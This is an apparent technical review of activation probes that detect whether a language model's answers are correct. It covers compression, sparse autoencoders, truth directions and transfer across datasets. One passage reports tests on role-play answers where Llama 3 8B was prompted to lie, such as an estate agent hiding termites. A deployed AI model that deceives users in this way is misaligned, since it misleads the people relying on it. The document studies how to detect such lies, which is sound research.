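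| Test dataset | Difference of means on activations | Logistic regression on text | Decision trees on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The decision trees did best on new TriviaQA questions but worst on all three other factual datasets, so TriviaQA test scores were a poor basis for choosing a method to use on other factual questions. The trees probably learned which trivia topics each model often gets wrong, which helps only on trivia.

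The activation direction transferred well to most factual questions but hardly at all to GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute this to a difference between factual and arithmetic correctness, but arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle, because the direction worked on sums such as 5 plus 2. The direction seems to fail on problems that take several steps of reasoning, although it may have scored well on sums only because larger numbers are harder.

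Training on more trivia questions didn't help with GSM8K, where the score stayed near chance. On the other datasets, about 160 questions were enough for good results, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the AUC to between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the model. The activations contained some signal about correctness on GSM8K, since classifiers trained on it had an accuracy of 65% to 67%, compared with 50% for those trained on trivia.

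This failure also counts against compression as a cure, because the direction already reduces each activation to one number.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained directions on each of the smaller datasets. Most of these directions were nearly at right angles to each other, apart from those for cities and notable people. They transferred less reliably than the direction trained on TriviaQA. TriviaQA covers many topics, so a single varied dataset may provide some of the benefit of joint training. Directions from the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, transferred well between more pairs of datasets than those from any other model.

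### Width or variety

Qwen2-7B allows the closest comparison of the two explanations. These are average AUCs on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, from the experiments by Cho and colleagues:

| Probe | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 dimensions | 0.55 | not reported |
| 5 PLS dimensions | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.905 |

Compression adds about 0.11 to 0.14 on this model, and joint training adds another 0.21 to 0.25, nearly twice as much. The benefit of joint training also has more support elsewhere. It helped all five instruction-tuned models, and Liu and colleagues found a gain of about 15 percentage points with a wide probe. The evidence that a small encoding helps comes from one model and an untuned penalty. Heindrich and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the penalty was tuned, and the one-dimensional rule did worst among the probes that Liu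 and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA.

The missing score matters most for deciding whether compression is necessary. If a full-width probe trained on the same three datasets also reached about 0.9, the encoding would add nothing when the training data are varied. Liu and colleagues' wide probe makes this plausible. So does BEATRICE, which ranked answers well on a trivia dataset left out of its training even though its encodings have hundreds of numbers. But an encoder might still help when each dataset has only a few labels, because each dataset then contributes more noise.

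Varied training data also helps only up to a point. The essay probes were trained on eight other collections, and their score still fell by more than a third on the ninth. Transfer probably depends on whether the training data include something close to the new task, and more factual questions may not be close enough to multi-step reasoning.

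## What compression throws away

In the Gaussian example, the five-number encoding keeps the whole signal by assumption, which is why it reached an accuracy of 0.93 with 200 labels. A real encoder keeps only part of the signal, and labelling more answers for the final probe can't recover the rest.

### Half the signal in five dimensions

Suppose the encoder projects each activation onto k directions at right angles to one another, chosen without the labels that will train the probe. The noise still has variance 1 in each direction. The whole signal has squared length m, and the part that lies within the k directions has squared length rm, where r is the fraction kept. The earlier formula for test accuracy then applies with rm in place of m and k in place of d:

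accuracy with the encoding ≈ Φ( rm / √(rm + k/n) )

With m = 2.25, d = 4,096, k = 5 and r = 0.5, the two probes compare as follows.

| Labels | Raw probe | Encoding with half the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The encoding barely improves after the first 200 labels because it is already close to its ceiling of Φ(√(rm)). The raw probe has a higher ceiling, 0.93, but approaches it slowly as labels are added.

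To find where they cross, set the two expressions inside Φ equal and square them:

r²m² / (rm + k/n) = m² / (m + d/n)

Cancelling m² and cross-multiplying gives r²(m + d/n) = rm + k/n. If k is much smaller than r²d, the k/n term hardly matters, and dropping it leaves

n = d / ( m(1/r − 1) )

For the numbers above, this is 4,096 / 2.25, or about 1,820 labels. (Keeping the k/n term gives 1,810.)

The crossover is proportional to d, since every extra dimension adds noise to the raw probe, and a stronger signal brings it down. It is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1:

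| Fraction of signal kept | Encoding's ceiling | Labels at which the raw probe catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 610 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 1,820 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 5,500 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 16,400 |

These figures depend on activations varying equally in every direction. In the earlier variant with 50 strong directions and 4,046 weak ones, the raw probe behaves as if d were about 50. It then takes fewer than 20 labels for the raw probe to overtake an encoding that keeps half the signal, so a lossy encoder is rarely worth using there.

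We can't observe r directly, but in this model we can estimate it from two AUCs. As the number of labels grows, the raw probe's AUC approaches Φ(√(2m)) and the encoding's approaches Φ(√(2rm)). If these limits are 0.95 and 0.90, the encoder has kept about 61% of the signal. With 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the raw probe would need about 4,700 labels to match the encoding's AUC of 0.90.

### Directions that PCA drops

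Five directions picked at random from 4,096 would keep about 0.1% of the signal and give an accuracy of 0.52. An encoder therefore has to find the directions that carry the signal, and PCA selects directions only by variance.

In a hypothetical activation with two numbers, the first depends on the question's topic, has a standard deviation of 10, and is unrelated to correctness. The second is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, where y is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. The second number alone predicts correctness with an AUC of 0.998, but its variance is only 1.25. The first has a variance of 100, which is 98.8% of the total. A rule that keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the variance, like the one in Di Cicco's probe, would therefore keep only the first number and leave the probe with an AUC of 0.5.

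Scaling every entry to the same variance before PCA doesn't reliably prevent this. If the model stores the sum and difference of these two numbers instead of the numbers themselves, both entries already have equal variance, and the first principal component is still the topic.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) criticized a growing misconception that low-variance components are rarely useful, and gave four examples in which they were as important as the high-variance ones.

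Correctness in real activations is probably less hidden than in the two-number example. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found two directions in Llama 3 8B that account for more than 60% of the variation between the average activations of true and false statements, after subtracting differences in topic and sentence form. The same two directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the original activations. That is a large share for two directions out of 4,096, so PCA that keeps 95% of the variance would very probably retain most of the information in them. PCA that keeps only two or three directions could easily lose that information, because the directions it keeps might mostly reflect topic and sentence form.

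Other summaries made without labels also lose most of the signal. Cho and colleagues tried five that reduce an activation to one number, including its length and the error of a small network trained to reconstruct it. On three models, none had an AUC above 0.62, while the best supervised methods had 0.76 to 0.89. Probes tended to do better at layers where the activations occupied fewer estimated dimensions, but the dimension estimate explained only 18% of the variation in AUC. Cho and colleagues conclude that the orientation of a subspace matters more than its size.

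### What sparse features lose

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the loss comes from keeping only a few of its many features. Cho and colleagues tested each of the 24,576 features of an SAE for GPT-2 against the TruthfulQA labels. Only 307 correlated significantly with correctness after correction for the number of tests. The best single feature explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, while a linear probe explained more than 35%.

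That comparison exaggerates the loss. The SAE was for layer 6, the deepest layer with one available, while the best probe used layer 11. Halfway through GPT-2, a probe had an AUC of only 0.704. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers form two bell curves of equal spread, that corresponds to about 13% of the variance. At the same layer, then, the probe may explain about twice as much as the best feature, not six times as much. (The 35% itself looks high, because the same conversion gives about 26% for the best GPT-2 probe's AUC of 0.80. It may include some overfitting.)

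Several features together can recover more, as Kantamneni and colleagues found, but with hundreds of features the encoding is no longer small.

Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is a weighted sum of about 34 active features. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, in which a specific feature (such as "golden retriever") can be active only when a more general one ("dog") is.

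They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations, matched each learned feature to the closest true one, and measured how well its being active predicted that the true feature was active. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

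A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.69. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the full activations, trained with the true labels, averaged 0.974. Allowing more features to be active at once raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision.

Some of this gap may come from the threshold. An SAE feature counts as a positive prediction whenever it is above zero, even if a higher cutoff would classify better, while logistic regression learns its cutoff from the labels. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso identify a real loss of information. They gave their SAEs 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to represent everything. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations with too few features can reduce its error by mixing several true features into one.

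Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features either. The matching pursuit SAE, which chooses its active features one at a time, had the lowest reconstruction error of the five types, but its features matched the true ones poorly. When the true features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved and its F1 fell. Someone who chooses an encoder by reconstruction error could therefore pick one that keeps less information about whether the answer is correct.

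The artificial activations are a favourable test in one respect, because every concept in them is a direction. Correctness in a language model may not be a single direction, in which case no single feature could represent it fully.

### Negated statements

Bürger and colleagues studied a case in which one direction fails. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" separates new true and false statements of that form, but not negated ones such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". To explain this, they model the activation of a statement about topic i as

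h ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does so too, but its sign flips under negation.

A probe that sees only affirmative statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. On negated statements, truth shifts the activation along t_G − t_P, so the probe's score shifts by

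(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If the two directions are equally long, the shift is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. A probe makes a similar error when it is applied to a new dataset in which a cue it relies on is reversed.

This pattern takes two dimensions to describe, but one is nearly enough to classify statements as true or false if the training data contain both affirmative and negated statements. The direction t_G alone had an AUC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues' final classifier also uses the position along a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, because the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. An encoder that keeps only the difference between the means of true and false statements would discard that second position, because negation doesn't predict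 truth.

They compared this classifier with wider and narrower ones, first on topics left out of training, then on 104 answers that Llama 3 8B wrote in role-plays. Some of the role-plays gave it a reason to lie, for example as an estate agent hiding termites.

| Classifier | New topics (%) | Role-play answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-number encoding | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Difference of means | 92.2 | 90.5 |
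| Logistic regression, 4,096 numbers | 94.6 | 79 |

On new topics, the two-number encoding trails the full-width probe by less than a point. On the role-plays, it is about 15 points more accurate than the full-width probe, whose accuracy varied a lot between training samples, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Its lead over the difference of means is much less certain, at about three answers out of 104. The role-play answers included only lies and truthful replies, so the result may not apply to answers that are wrong because the model doesn't know the right one.

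Some of what the encoding discards would have helped on familiar topics. After Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. An encoder that drops such topic-specific directions does worse on cities but may transfer better. It may also lose other structure, since Bürger and colleagues show only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. Cho and colleagues did not test negated statements.

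### Several kinds of uncertainty

This problem would be broader if language models represented the chance of being wrong differently for different tasks. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate logistic regression on each of 16 datasets, covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code, to predict whether the model's next answer would be right. Most of the directions the probes learned were nearly at right angles to each other, and most of the probes fell close to chance on other datasets. There were exceptions among the fact-recall datasets and among three sets of mathematics word problems, where a probe trained on one set often worked on another.

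If these directions are at right angles and equally long, replacing j of them with their average keeps a fraction r = 1/j of the squared signal for each task. With m = 2.25, the best possible accuracy falls from 0.93 for one task to 0.81 for three and 0.65 for sixteen. To avoid this loss, the encoding would need one dimension for each kind of uncertainty.

Right angles between learned directions are only weak evidence for this, because estimation noise also produces them. In the Gaussian example with 200 labels, two raw probes trained on different samples from the same dataset would have a cosine of m/(m + d/n), or about 0.10, even though there is only one true direction. The failed transfer is better evidence, since those two probes would do equally well on each other's test answers. But Cohen and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, which can understate it when the threshold doesn't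 suit the new dataset. So there could be far fewer than 16 separate kinds.

### Where the error was

Encoders that summarise a whole answer lose the location of the error. Suppose a mistake shifts one entry of one token's activation by 5 in a 500-token answer. Averaging over the tokens reduces that shift to 0.01. Taking the maximum keeps the 5 if no other token has a larger value in that entry, but it doesn't record which token the value came from, and two mistakes can look the same as one. BEATRICE combines these two summaries, so its final score can't show which part of an answer is wrong.

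The learned weights in Gnosis show which positions contribute most to the summary. However, a large weight doesn't necessarily mark where the error is, because Gnosis's earlier layers mix information between positions before the weights are applied.

The labels limit what an encoder learns to keep. Liu and colleagues, who built BEATRICE, point out that a model can reach a correct final answer despite failing at an intermediate step. Training an encoder only on whether the final answer is right does not reward it for keeping signs of such a failure, and somewhat favors discarding them. Losing these signs matters little to someone deciding whether to accept an answer, but a lot to someone checking its reasoning.

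### What other signals can add

Liu and colleagues also measured how much information available elsewhere in the model is missing from an encoding of activations alone. Detectors using token probabilities, update sizes or attention each correctly judged between a third and a half of the answers that the activations-only detector misjudged.

Guessing would do just as well, so this result is weak evidence that the activation encoding omits a great deal. Every detector's threshold was set so that it flagged as many answers as were actually wrong, which means each detector has as many false alarms as missed errors. A detector that flagged the same number of answers at random would therefore correct half of another detector's mistakes on average. The overlap mainly shows that the detectors tend to fail on the same answers.

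Combining the signals is a fairer test, and the gains were small. On three datasets left out of training, BEATRICE's AUC was 0.007 to 0.020 higher than the activations-only encoder's. So the activation encoding already captures most of what the other signals could add, though it does miss some useful information, which matters more on unfamiliar questions.

### Storage, speed and inspection

An encoding can be useful even if it loses some accuracy. At two bytes per number, one activation from Qwen3-4B takes 5,120 bytes and a five-number encoding takes 10. For a million answers, storing one activation each takes 5.1 gigabytes, while storing one encoding each takes 10 megabytes. Storing the activations at every layer and token would take about 37 megabytes for a single 200-token answer. If someone later wants to probe for a different property, the encoding may not contain it, and they would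 then have to run the text through the model again.

Compression saves time when training a linear probe, but not when using it. A raw probe on Qwen3-4B needs 2,560 multiplications, while computing five encoded numbers first takes five times as many. Multiplying the encoder's matrix and the probe's weights together in advance avoids the extra work, since the result is a single vector of 2,560 weights. Either way, the number of multiplications is trivial beside the billions that the language model performs for each token. The savings in training are greatest for methods that estimate how every pair of inputs varies together, which takes a table of about 6.6 million entries for the full activation and 25 for the encoding.

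A short encoding is easier to inspect because three numbers can be plotted, but plots can mislead. When Cho and colleagues plotted the first three PLS dimensions, correct and incorrect answers looked more separated in the GPT-2 models than in the larger ones, even though the GPT-2 probes had much lower AUCs.

The individual numbers have no fixed meaning either. A linear probe can make the same predictions if two encoded numbers are replaced with their sum and difference, so its performance gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other. Cho and colleagues therefore make no claim about what each PLS dimension represents.

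SAE features are weaker predictors but easier to label. In GPT-2, the features most associated with wrong answers responded to hedging and abstract language, while those most associated with right answers responded to named people and places, numbers and specific facts. These labels help in judging whether to trust a probe on new data, because a probe that relies on hedging may be detecting how TruthfulQA's wrong answers were written.
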